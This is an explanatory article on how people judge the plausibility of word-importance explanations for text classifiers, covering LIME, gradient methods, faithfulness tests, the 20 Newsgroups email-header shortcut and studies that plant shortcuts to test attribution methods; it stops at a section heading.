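# How People Judge the Plausibility of Word-Importance Explanations for Text Classifiers

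## Attribution scores, plausibility and faithfulness

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters sort email into wanted and unwanted, moderation systems sort comments into toxic and acceptable, and sentiment classifiers, which much of the research in this area uses, sort reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled. Nobody writes down the rules they learn, so it is hard to find out why a classifier chose a particular class for a text. One common approach is an attribution explanation, which lists the words in the text and scores each one by how much it contributed to the prediction.

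Readers find some of these lists convincing and others not. If a sentiment classifier calls a review negative, few readers will object when "dreadful" has the highest score, but many will when "Tuesday" does. Whether the objection applies to the classifier, as it seems to, depends on where the scores come from and what exactly the reader is judging.

### How the scores are computed

A classifier's output is a set of probabilities, one for each class. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, set out the usual convention: the class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. The simplest importance score follows directly. Delete one word, run the classifier again, and record how far the confidence falls:

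importance of a word = probability of the class with the word − probability without it

Take an invented review, "Slow film, wonderfully acted", which a classifier calls positive with probability 0.90.

| Word removed | Probability of "positive" without it | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| wonderfully | 0.52 | +0.38 |
| acted | 0.86 | +0.04 |
| film | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| slow | 0.97 | −0.07 |

A high positive score means the word pushed the model towards the predicted class, a negative score means it pushed the model away, and a score near zero means the prediction hardly depended on it. The method is old and takes little compute, and *AISA* (2026), a safety assistant for highway construction, still uses the same formula. The method's weakness is that it removes words one at a time. If a review praises a film in four ways, deleting a word from one leaves the other three, and the prediction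 may barely change. Wallace and colleagues found that their own variant of the method sometimes gave no word in such a review a significant score.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) gets round this by deleting many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it, and Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, described what the standard software does with a text:

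1. It counts the distinct words, draws a random number between one and that count, and deletes that many randomly chosen words, including every repeat of each. It does this 5,000 times, which yields 5,000 damaged copies of the text.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the class in question.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to how much of the original is left. If a fraction *t* of the words is gone, the weight is exp(−(1 − √(1 − *t*))² / 2ν²), where ν is a setting with default value 0.25. A copy that lacks a tenth of its words counts for about 0.98, one that lacks half for 0.50, and one that lacks nine tenths for 0.02.
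4. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of each word. The coefficient of a word in this model is its importance score, and the user normally sees only the largest few.

LIME does all this without access to the inside of the classifier, which is a large part of its appeal, but its scores describe the linear stand-in rather than the classifier itself. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that where a classifier behaves very non-linearly even near the given text, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. Mardaoui and Garreau proved some reassuring results for simple cases, e.g., that LIME approximately recovers each word's real contribution when the classifier is linear. But they found no principled way to choose ν. In one of their examples, using the same text and classifier, the word "came" had a negative score with ν near 0.1 and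 a positive score with ν above 0.2.

A third family of methods works only on neural networks and uses gradients. A network first turns each word into a vector of numbers, and the gradient measures how much the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. Some researchers use the length of the gradient as the score, which is always positive and so doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the prediction. Others multiply the gradient by the word's vector ("gradient times input"), which approximates the effect of removing the word. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from an empty baseline to the real text, because a network that fits its data well can have gradients close to zero at the text itself. Bastings and Filippova (2020) pointed out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the plain gradient measures how sensitive the output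 is to a word, while the other two methods measure the word's marginal effect on the prediction.

So some disagreement between methods is expected, but it can be extreme. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four methods on one film review and one classifier, built on Google's language model BERT. The word "eastwood" had the highest score in the review under gradient length, the lowest under LIME and gradient times input, and a middling one under integrated gradients. A developer who suspected the classifier of reacting to actors' names could have found evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

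### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the classifier used to reach its prediction. Some papers call the first "persuasiveness" and the second "fidelity", but the distinction is still in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large AI models, defines the two properties in much the same way.

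An explanation can have either property without the other. To show plausibility without faithfulness, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) starts with a system whose explanation is both convincing and accurate, then replaces the system with one that reaches the same answer in a different way, but keeps the explanation. Readers will find the explanation just as convincing, but it no longer describes the system that produced the answer.

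An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, which is easier to show with a classifier whose flaws are known in advance. For *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) deliberately trained one. They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews, and inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones. This created a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but does not hold in general. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. Even so, accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the name added to negative training reviews, and accuracy on negative test reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the name added to positive ones. Where one of these names changed the prediction, an explanation that ranks the name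 as the most important word is faithful, though it will look absurd to almost any reader.

Researchers have often assumed that plausibility and faithfulness trade off against each other. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) compared several attribution methods across language tasks and found that doing well on both seems possible. However, it measured plausibility against explanations written by GPT-4, so its plausibility results reflect agreement with a language model, not with human readers.

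Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the classifier well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by experimenting on the classifier, and two of the standard tests again work by deleting words. Sufficiency keeps only the words that the explanation picks out and measures how much confidence the classifier loses, so a small loss is good. Comprehensiveness deletes those words instead, so a large loss is good. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) still uses both tests.

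The two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In an invented example, a classifier calls the phrase "charming, never dull" positive with probability 0.92, and one explanation picks out "charming" while another picks out "never". "Charming" alone gets 0.90, and "never dull" without it gets 0.80. "Never" alone gets 0.45, and "charming, dull" without it gets 0.50. By sufficiency the first explanation is far better, because keeping only its word lowers the probability by 0.02 rather than 0.47. By comprehensiveness the second is better, because removing its word lowers the probability by 0.42 rather than 0.12. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that such reversals occur between each pair of three common measures, including these two. They concluded that choosing a measure is a substantive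 decision that has to be justified by the purpose of the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem, because every available test is a proxy with its own assumptions. A statement that an attribution method "is faithful" therefore means that it scored well on a particular test.

### Three questions one can put to a reader

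Experiments with human readers differ in what they ask, and the answers are not interchangeable.

"Does this explanation make sense?" is a question about plausibility. To answer it, readers compare the high-scoring words with what they know about the language and the subject. There is no correct answer to check against, although some researchers instead measure how much the high-scoring words overlap with words that annotators have marked.

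The correct answer to "How important was this word to the model?" depends only on the score the explanation displays. If an actor's name has the longest bar, the correct answer is "very important", even if that seems silly. A reader who answers "not very" is giving an opinion about how language works instead of reporting the score.

To answer "What will the model predict?", the reader has to work out the hidden prediction from the text and the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg call this forward simulation and discuss it as a way to test whether an explanation leads to the same decisions as the classifier it is supposed to describe. This question also has a correct answer, which is whatever the classifier predicts.

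The same reader can respond quite differently to all three. For example, the actor-name classifier might receive a review by someone who fell asleep during the film, with an explanation that gives the highest score to the "good" actor's name. A careful reader will say that the explanation makes no sense, that the name was very important, and that the classifier will predict "positive". The reader gets the prediction right only by trusting an implausible explanation. On easier texts, if the classifier is usually correct, a reader can do well at forward simulation by ignoring the explanation and guessing the true label.

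Explanations can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its predictions. Better decisions in such a test show that plausibility correlates with correctness, which is useful to know, but they are not evidence of faithfulness.

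### What an implausible explanation can mean

High attribution scores on words with no apparent connection in meaning to the predicted class have at least three possible causes.

The classifier may really rely on a spurious correlation, as it did with the actors' names and as a well-known newsgroup classifier did with email headers.

Alternatively, the attribution method may be wrong. To test for this, Bastings and colleagues added artificial tokens to copies of real texts, so that the token alone determined the label, and trained classifiers on a mix of original and altered texts. These classifiers scored close to 100% on test texts where only the token indicated the label, while classifiers without that training scored 50%, which is chance. The token therefore had to be the most important word, and a faithful method had to rank it first. For BERT on short film reviews, gradient length ranked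 it first in 99% of cases, LIME with 3,000 damaged copies per text in 98%, and gradient times input in only 29%. On an LSTM, an older type of network, gradient times input ranked the token first every time. Someone who used that method on BERT would have seen another word ranked first in about seven cases out of ten, and might well have blamed the classifier for it.

The third possibility is that the reader is wrong and the word is a good clue. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) notes that what is plausible to a domain expert may not be plausible to a layperson. If a classifier assigns the code for diabetes to a hospital record and scores "metformin" highly, a clinician will find the score plausible, but someone who has never heard of the drug may think the word is unrelated.

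In practice, even specialists find these causes hard to tell apart. Wallace and colleagues noticed that word omission gave "terribly" a negative score in the phrase "talented and terribly charismatic", as if it counted against a positive review. They built 66 more examples by putting "terribly" before words such as "wonderful" in positive reviews, and ranked the words in each example, with 1 as the most negative. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.68. They blamed the use of confidence, which they regard as an unreliable measure of a network's uncertainty. When they replaced it with a measure of how many similar training examples belonged to the predicted class, the average rank rose to 7.9. But the original scores were calculated correctly. Removing "terribly" did raise the classifier's confidence, so one could just as well blame the classifier for mishandling the idiom as blame the method.

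Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, laid out the combinations:

| What the classifier really uses | The explanation is | To a reader it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible features | faithful | plausible |
| Sensible features | unfaithful | implausible |
| Odd features | faithful | implausible |
| Odd features | unfaithful | either way |

The table applies only if the reader's idea of "sensible" is correct, so it leaves out the third cause. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations. It also concludes that people cannot confidently say which of the first two causes, a faulty method or a flawed model, produced an unexpected explanation. It describes misplaced trust in a flawed model as the more serious of the possible errors.

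How much we can learn about the classifier from a reader's rejection of an explanation depends on how common each cause of rejection is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 correct predictions rest on a spurious correlation, and that the attribution method is faithful 80% of the time. Suppose also that, for spurious predictions, readers reject every faithful explanation and half of the unfaithful ones, and that, for sound predictions, they reject every unfaithful explanation and, by mistake, 5% of the faithful ones. They will then reject 306 explanations, of which only 90 (29%) concern a spurious prediction. Another 180 are rejected because the method was unfaithful, and 36 because the readers made a mistake. Readers also miss ten spurious predictions because the unfaithful explanations look plausible. If the method were faithful 98% of the time, about 61% of rejections would reflect a real fault in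 the classifier. The readers behave the same way in both cases, so we cannot tell from their judgements alone which case applies.

Distinguishing the causes requires evidence from outside the explanation. Researchers can replace the suspicious word with a neutral one and see whether the prediction changes, as Eshuijs and colleagues did to confirm the effect of the names. They can also test the attribution method on a classifier with a planted shortcut. To check the reader's judgment, they can test whether the supposedly unrelated word predicts the class in new data from another source.

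### Are prior beliefs a flaw or the point?

Wang and Wang draw a harsher conclusion from the same table. Plausibility measures compare an explanation with prior knowledge, which is independent of the classifier because readers had beliefs about what makes a review negative before the classifier existed. In their view, these measures therefore provide no useful information about how the classifier works, and they give a faithful explanation a lower score when it shows something strange.

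Wang and Wang demonstrated this with images. Their handwritten digit classifier was a simple linear model, whose weights show exactly how it works. A common plausibility measure, the Pointing Game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object in the picture, and the model scored 100%. The researchers then altered the weights for the top left pixel so that it always contributed most. Because the change raised every digit's score equally, no prediction changed, and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The Pointing Game score fell to zero, although the explanation described the model exactly both times.

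The reply is that people need prior beliefs to recognise a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues made this case when they introduced LIME, arguing that users can draw on their knowledge of the subject to accept or reject a prediction once they see the reasons for it. They cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. If an explanation listed the ID number, a reader wouldbe able to spot the problem only if they already believed that ID numbers do not cause disease.

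The two positions are closer than they sound. Wang and Wang write that a mismatch between explanation and prior knowledge "should be ascribed to the model", and that explanations are meant to reveal such mismatches so that developers can debug. They object to using plausibility to grade the attribution method. Similarly, *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, uses human rationales (the words people mark as the reason for a label) to check whether a classifier is right for the right reasons, but argues against calling agreement with them the explanation's accuracy. The reply seems right, provided the explanation is faithful. Prior beliefs are then a reasonable test of the classifier, subject to the reader's own mistakes. If the explanation is unfaithful, the reader is assessing reasons that the classifier never used. Even the digit example fits this reading, because the score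 of zero is useless as a grade for the explanation but did reflect the model's strange (if harmless) dependence on an empty corner.

The condition is easiest to violate when developers optimise explanations to look good. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) accept that users will judge a model's steps by their prior knowledge, but object to making plausibility a goal of the explanation system. In their fictional example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The classifier predicts "negative" because "Iran" correlates with negative reviews in its training data, and would predict "positive" if the word were "Hawaii". A component that has learned to imitate human rationales highlights "disappointed" instead. A person would have picked the same word,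 so readers have no reason to suspect that "Iran" affected the prediction.

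## Newsgroup posts: readers reject a classifier that relies on email headers

The best-known case of readers rejecting a classifier because of its explanations comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard method at the time, to separate posts in a newsgroup about Christianity from posts in one about atheism. (Newsgroups were public discussion boards whose posts looked like emails, with header lines above the text.) The classifier used only the individual words in a post, and it got 94% of the test posts right. But when the researchers ran LIME on one of its predictions, the explanation featured "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words whose meanings have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism.

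### Why the headers gave the newsgroup away

The posts are from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 posts on 20 topics that researchers have long used to compare classifiers. "Posting" and "Host" come from a header line, NNTP-Posting-Host, which names the computer that sent the post. Not every post has this line, and it is more common in some groups than in others, according to *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a guide that accompanies the popular software library scikit-learn. For the two religion groups, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a short article for practitioners, reports that "posting" appears in 21.6% of the training posts but in only two of the posts about Christianity. A program that answered "atheism" whenever it found the word would therefore be right about 99% of the time on a fifth of the posts, without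 using anything the writers said about religion.

Test accuracy could not reveal the classifier's reliance on email headers, because the test posts came from the same newsgroups as the training posts. The header word "Posting" appears in almost 20% of the test posts, and again only two of those are about Christianity.

Deleting the headers doesn't solve the problem either. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the classifier then picked out the names of frequent posters. The scikit-learn guide shows the effect of such clues on a different classifier, using four groups, including the atheism group. That classifier's F-score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.88 on complete posts to 0.77 when the library stripped headers, signatures and quoted passages from the test posts. The words it relied on most for the atheism group included "livesey", "keith" and "caltech".

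The researchers themselves were the first readers to object. They believed that a header line has nothing to do with religion, and they predicted that the pattern would fail elsewhere, since a Christian or atheist web page has no NNTP-Posting-Host line. This prediction makes the header words a fault, because the header would be excellent evidence for someone who only wanted to sort old posts from these two newsgroups.

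To test the prediction, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. They also trained a second version of the classifier after removing by hand many of the words they expected not to generalise.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on religious and atheist web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Retrained after cleaning | 88.6% | 69.0% |

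Guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned little that helped it classify them. Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by test accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

### Crowdworkers pick the better classifier and repair the worse one

The researchers then tested whether other people would reach the same verdict. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning, and showed them explanations from both classifiers side by side. Each worker saw six posts, with six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The task had four versions, each with 100 workers. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler "greedy" method, which deletes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes.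 The posts were either sampled at random or chosen by a procedure called submodular pick.

Submodular pick is designed to select a few posts whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible. It weights each word by the square root of its total importance across all posts, then adds posts one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the most weight in words not yet covered. Ribeiro and colleagues found that workers who saw LIME explanations of posts selected this way chose the right classifier 89% of the time. Workers also did well in the other versions, but they did worse with random posts than with selected ones, and worse with the greedy method than with LIME.

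The comparison was fairly easy. The researchers had cleaned the second classifier using their own judgement of which words did not belong, so the experiment partly shows that crowdworkers share that judgement. The result is more than agreement between the two groups because tests on the web pages confirm that the classifier with the more plausible explanations did generalise better.

In the next, harder experiment, ten workers saw explanations of the worse classifier's predictions on ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should stop using. The researchers retrained the classifier without each worker's marked words, producing ten new classifiers, and passed each one to five more workers. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. The workers did not know about the web pages and could judge the words only by their meaning.

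Average accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so it took under 11 minutes of sequential work to produce a much better classifier. The procedure removed about 200 words per classifier when submodular pick chose the posts, and 157 when the posts were random. Workers largely agreed on which words to remove, with at least half of them selecting 174 of the 200 words and all of them selecting 68.

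This is good evidence that, in this dataset, words that look unrelated to the class tend not to generalise. But it is evidence about the words as a group, because the researchers measured accuracy after deleting whole batches. A worker could have removed some useful words along with the headers and still improved the classifier. The 20 Newsgroups dataset is also unusually well suited to this test, because so many of its spurious correlations come from email formatting that is obviously unrelated to religion.

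### Simulated readers and what they take for granted

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated readers so they could test more classifiers. They trained several types of classifier on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and labelled a random quarter of the words "untrustworthy". If deleting these words from a review changed the classifier's prediction, the prediction counted as untrustworthy. The simulated reader had to judge from a ten-word explanation whether to trust the prediction. With LIME, it subtracted the scores of the untrustworthy words from the total and rejected the prediction if LIME's linear model then predicted the other class.

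Suppose LIME's linear model gives a review a 0.70 probability of being positive, with scores of +0.15 for "superb", +0.08 for "chapter" and +0.06 for "Tuesday". If "chapter" and "Tuesday" are on the untrustworthy list, the simulated reader subtracts 0.14, gets 0.56 and accepts the prediction. If "superb" is also on the list, the result is 0.41 and the reader rejects the prediction.

The researchers scored the simulated readers by F1, which combines the share of trustworthy predictions they accepted with the share of their acceptances that were correct. Wizwand's benchmark listing *Trustworthiness evaluation on Books* reports scores for book reviews of 94.5 to 96.7 with LIME, depending on the classifier. Parzen, an older gradient-based method, scored 84.0 to 94.3, the greedy method 45.0 to 53.7, and ten randomly chosen words less than 15.

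The last two figures make LIME look better than it should. The greedy method and random choice don't give scores to subtract, so for them the simulated reader rejected any prediction whose explanation contained even one untrustworthy word. Ten random words are all trustworthy only about 6% of the time (0.75 to the power of 10), so this reader would reject about 94% of predictions with random explanations, whatever the classifier had done. Parzen is the fairer comparison because its simulated readers followed the same rule as LIME's, and the gap between those two methods is much smaller.

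In a second simulation, the researchers added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each artificial word appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, while in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. They trained pairs of random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) and kept those with almost identical validation accuracy but test accuracies at least five percentage points apart. The simulated reader distrusted every artificial word in the explanations it received and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those words. Across 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest more often than the greedy method, and submodular pick helped most when the reader received only a few explanations.

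Both simulations assume a reader who recognises every untrustworthy word, never suspects a good one, and weighs the words by their exact scores. In the first, the list of untrustworthy words is also random, so "superb" is as likely to be on it as "Tuesday" and the meaning of the words plays no part. The simulations therefore test whether LIME's scores contain enough information for a perfect reader to reach the right verdict. A real reader might reject a prediction over one silly word with a tiny score, or accept a header word that happens to look religious. Later automated trust checks replace the random list with a program that judges meaning, but this removes only one of these assumptions.

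### Three tasks with less striking results

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, gave people a similar choice between two classifiers and got a much weaker result. They used convolutional networks, which detect short phrases, to classify Amazon product reviews and abstracts of papers in computer science, mathematics and physics. Crowdworkers judged the reviews, with three answers per question, and students and graduates in relevant fields judged the abstracts. In all, 488 people took part. Each task used 100 reviews and 100 abstracts, half of them misclassified.

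The participants' answers determined the score of the explanation method. A confident correct answer earned +1 and an unconfident one +0.5, with the same amounts deducted for wrong answers. Pure guessing therefore averages zero when there are two options, and less than zero when there are three, as when participants had to name the subject of an abstract. The three tasks were:

1. Choose the more reasonable of two networks that predict the same class for a text, given the text and the three words or phrases most important to each network.
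2. Guess the class from the top three words or phrases alone, for a prediction made with more than 90% confidence. The "correct" answer is the class that the network predicted, even if the network was wrong.
3. Guess the true class for a prediction made with less than 70% confidence, given the predicted probabilities and the top three words or phrases for and against, but not the text.

| Task | Text | LIME | Randomly chosen words | Best of nine methods |
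|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the better network | Reviews | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| | Abstracts | 0.03 | −0.11 | 0.12 |
| 2. Guess the prediction | Reviews | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| | Abstracts | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 3. Resolve an uncertain case | Reviews | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | Abstracts | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The first task is the closest to the newsgroup experiment. On this scale, choosing correctly 89% of the time would score 0.78 if everyone were confident and 0.39 if nobody were. For the reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlighting, and the crowdworkers often disagreed with each other. Results were slightly better for the abstracts when both networks had classified the text correctly. The top score there was 0.24, for a method that passes the network's output back through its layers to phrases in the text.

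The most likely reason for the gap is the kind of fault in the worse network. For the reviews, that network was undertrained. It had gone through the data once instead of eight times, and its F-score was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the better network. It had no fault like the reliance on "Posting" that readers could see in an explanation. For the abstracts, the researchers trained the worse network on one narrow subfield per subject, such as quantum physics for physics. A network like that might rely too heavily on "quantum", but no reader would object to that word as a reason for "physics". These participants also had less evidence, since they judged one text at a time and the newsgroup workers saw six.

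Some of the participants' preferences were unrelated to the networks. Between two explanations of similar quality, they preferred the one with more highlighted passages. They also said they sometimes marked down a passage because its highlighting was awkward, e.g., if it covered the end of one sentence and the start of the next.

LIME did far better on the second task, which measures how well the words point to the predicted class, and this was the only task in which it clearly beat the alternatives. Part of that success should worry anyone who uses plausibility as a sign of correctness, because three words were usually enough to make people name the network's class, including when the full review would have led them to a different answer. LIME's score on reviews was 0.74 when the network was right and 0.64 when it was wrong.

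In the third task, people sometimes needed to disagree with the classifier, but on reviews they mostly went along with its predicted probabilities. LIME scored 0.50 when the uncertain prediction was correct and −0.45 when it was wrong, and random words scored almost the same (0.53 and −0.43). In one review of kitchen tongs, LIME listed "comfortably" as evidence for "positive". Without the text, a reader couldn't know that the customer had complained that the handles didn't fit comfortably in the hand.

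One of the exceptions resembled the newsgroup case. A network gave an abstract a probability of 0.48 for physics and 0.07 for computer science, which was the true class. In the explanation, phrases about bandit settings, the Wasserstein distance and policy gradients counted as evidence for physics. A participant recognised these as machine learning topics and confidently chose computer science. The participant could detect the mistake from the implausible explanation because they knew which class the phrases belonged to.

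### The verdict can depend on which post the reader sees

The newsgroup workers chose better when submodular pick selected the posts, so their verdict depended partly on which posts they saw. The explanation of a single post can also vary, because LIME deletes words at random and each run can produce a different list. To measure this variation, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, trained a simple classifier on two pairs of newsgroups, Christianity against atheism and electronics against cryptography, with test accuracies of 91% and 92%. They then ran LIME 100 times on the same post and counted how often each word made the top few.

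For one post from the electronics and cryptography pair, the same three words ranked highest in every run: "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". Zhang and colleagues considered all three relevant and wrote that they made the classifier seem very credible. For a second post, the top words were almost all uninformative, so readers would have trusted or rejected the classifier depending on which post they saw. In the Christianity and atheism pair, the selected words could change from run to run, and many of those selected most often were also uninformative.

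But the first explanation should not have reassured anyone. Netcom was an internet provider, and Sternlight was the surname of a frequent contributor to the cryptography newsgroup. Like "livesey" and "caltech", these clues would be useless on a text from another source. The classifier probably relied on a spurious correlation in both posts, but in the first it looked like expertise. Readers who accept a word as related to the topic because it appears among relevant words make the opposite error from a layperson who rejects a drug name as unrelated to diabetes.

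The study's clearest evidence of instability comes from artificial data. The researchers generated points with eight features and used a decision tree to assign each point to one of six regions, with three features determining the label in each region. LIME often selected the features that the tree used to divide the regions instead of the three that determined the label. These explanations could still have been correct, because LIME was explaining a random forest trained on the data, and the forest might not have learned the local rules. In one region, however, sampling ten times closer to the point produced the correct three features, so the forest had learned them there and LIME's default setting had missed them.

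### Do the methods find a shortcut that researchers planted?

The newsgroup and artificial data don't show how often a method will reveal a real shortcut to the reader. To measure that, researchers need to know in advance what the classifier uses. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, LIME and gradient length almost always gave the top score to a single planted word that decided the label, at least for the BERT classifiers. But real shortcuts often involve several words. Sentiment classifiers built on BERT learn to ignore most of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", and the "3" means little without the "10".

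Bastings and colleagues therefore planted two more complicated rules. In one, a word decided the label only if a second word was also present. In the other, the label depended on the order of two words. They measured what share of the planted words appeared at the top of the list: in first place for the single word, and in the first two places for the pairs. These are the results for BERT:

| Planted rule | Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
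|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | LIME | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| | Gradient length | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Word plus companion | LIME | 88% | 77% | 59% |
| | Gradient length | 99% | 87% | 99% |
| Order of two words | LIME | 77% | 71% | 78% |
| | Gradient length | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Gradient length's apparent advantage depends on the classifier. On an LSTM, it found only about half of the planted words under either of the two-word rules. In the comments where word order decided the label, a reader would have had to go about 13 words down the list, on average, to find both. Settings also matter. LIME found the single word in 100% of the Wikipedia comments with 3,000 damaged copies of each text, but in only 67% with 100 copies. Integrated gradients found it in 99% of the long film reviews with one choice of empty baseline and in 28% with another. These differences are large, but smaller ones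 would mean little because each figure comes from a single trained model.

The planted words were also artificial symbols that completely determined the label. A 2025 experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues, which planted actors' names in film reviews, is closer to a real spurious correlation. The researchers did not check whether the name ranked first, so it is not an exact repeat. They inserted either a name that the classifier had learned to associate with negative reviews or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews, then measured how well the importance scores separated the two. LIME separated them better than integrated gradients did, and about as well as a new method that traces the scores through the parts of the network that respond to the names. The new method left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which helps when the right cutoff is unknown, and it runs the classifier once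 per review instead of 3,000 times.

The same experiment suggests that a classifier can learn such a shortcut from a small share of its training data. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier misclassified every review with a misleading name. "Posting" appeared in more than 20% of the newsgroup posts, although the newsgroup classifier was much simpler.

Outside such experiments, nobody has planted the shortcut, and the classifier may not rely on a strange word that correlates with the label. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, make this point about a standard dataset of sentence pairs, where a classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but a classifier trained on the dataset may or may not use the word. Their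 software has a language model propose suspicious patterns, keeps those that reliably correlate with a label, and rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. The pattern counts as a shortcut only if the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls. Of ten patterns tested this way, BERT relied on nine and the similar model RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. On film reviews, the software found no pattern that the classifiers relied on.

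## Annotators label individual predictions as trustworthy or untrustworthy

The workers who compared the two newsgroup classifiers gave one verdict on each classifier as a whole. A developer who wants to know which particular predictions to worry about needs a verdict on each of them. So does anyone who hopes to replace the human reader with a program, since the program's answers have to be compared with something. For that purpose, Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, assembled about 8,000 labelled predictions. (In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is acceptable.)

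They call a prediction trustworthy if it is correct and the reasoning behind it is plausible. They leave out wrong predictions because the mistake matters more than the reasons for it. To simulate human judgement, they treat the reasoning as plausible if the most important words are related in meaning to the predicted class. They use "related" broadly, to include opposites such as "hot" and "cold" and associations such as "penguin" and "Antarctica". Whether a word is related also depends on context. For example, "bank" is related to economics in a sentence about small firms, but not in one about a river.

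Only 245 of the 8,000 labels, or 3%, come from people who saw an explanation with scores and said whether the prediction was trustworthy. The labels are therefore limited evidence on whether people judge explanations by relatedness.

### From 1,000 predictions to 245 verdicts

Nguyen Tung and colleagues used six public datasets and a ready-made classifier for each. Two of the datasets contain film reviews, and the others contain Amazon reviews, news articles, questions from Yahoo Answers and short messages sorted by emotion. Three trained participants reviewed a random sample of 1,000 predictions. They guessed the class from the text, then looked at the classifier's prediction and LIME's explanation of it, and labelled the prediction trustworthy or untrustworthy. The researchers used the most common verdict as the final label for each prediction.

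The researchers kept a prediction only if the classifier and the participants had both chosen the correct class. That left 245 predictions, 226 of them trustworthy and 19 untrustworthy.

Some of the same researchers had tried this in an earlier project, with themselves as the annotators. They too guessed the class first, then looked at the ten most important words and their scores. They started with 501 items and kept 328, labelling 293 trustworthy, 21 untrustworthy and 14 undefined. They dropped the other 173, 139 of them because of a wrong guess.

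Dropping such items makes sense because someone who has misread a text, or doesn't know the subject, is badly placed to say which words are good reasons for its class. But the rule also removes difficult texts, and in the later project it seems to have removed many. The six classifiers' accuracies ranged from 75% on the Yahoo questions to 96% on the Amazon reviews. Even if every sampled prediction had come from the Yahoo classifier, about 750 of the 1,000 would have been correct, so the classifiers' mistakes can't explain at least 500 of the exclusions. Presumably the participants guessed the wrong class for most of those. That is easy to do with the Yahoo questions, which fall into ten topics. A question about a school football team, for example, could belong under education or sports.

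The remaining texts therefore have a fairly obvious class. Such texts usually contain plenty of clear evidence for both the classifier and the reader, so the high acceptance rates (92% in the later project and 89% in the earlier one) are a poor guide to how people would judge explanations of harder texts. Because these rates were so high, the two projects together recorded only 40 rejections.

### An Amazon review with the wrong words on top

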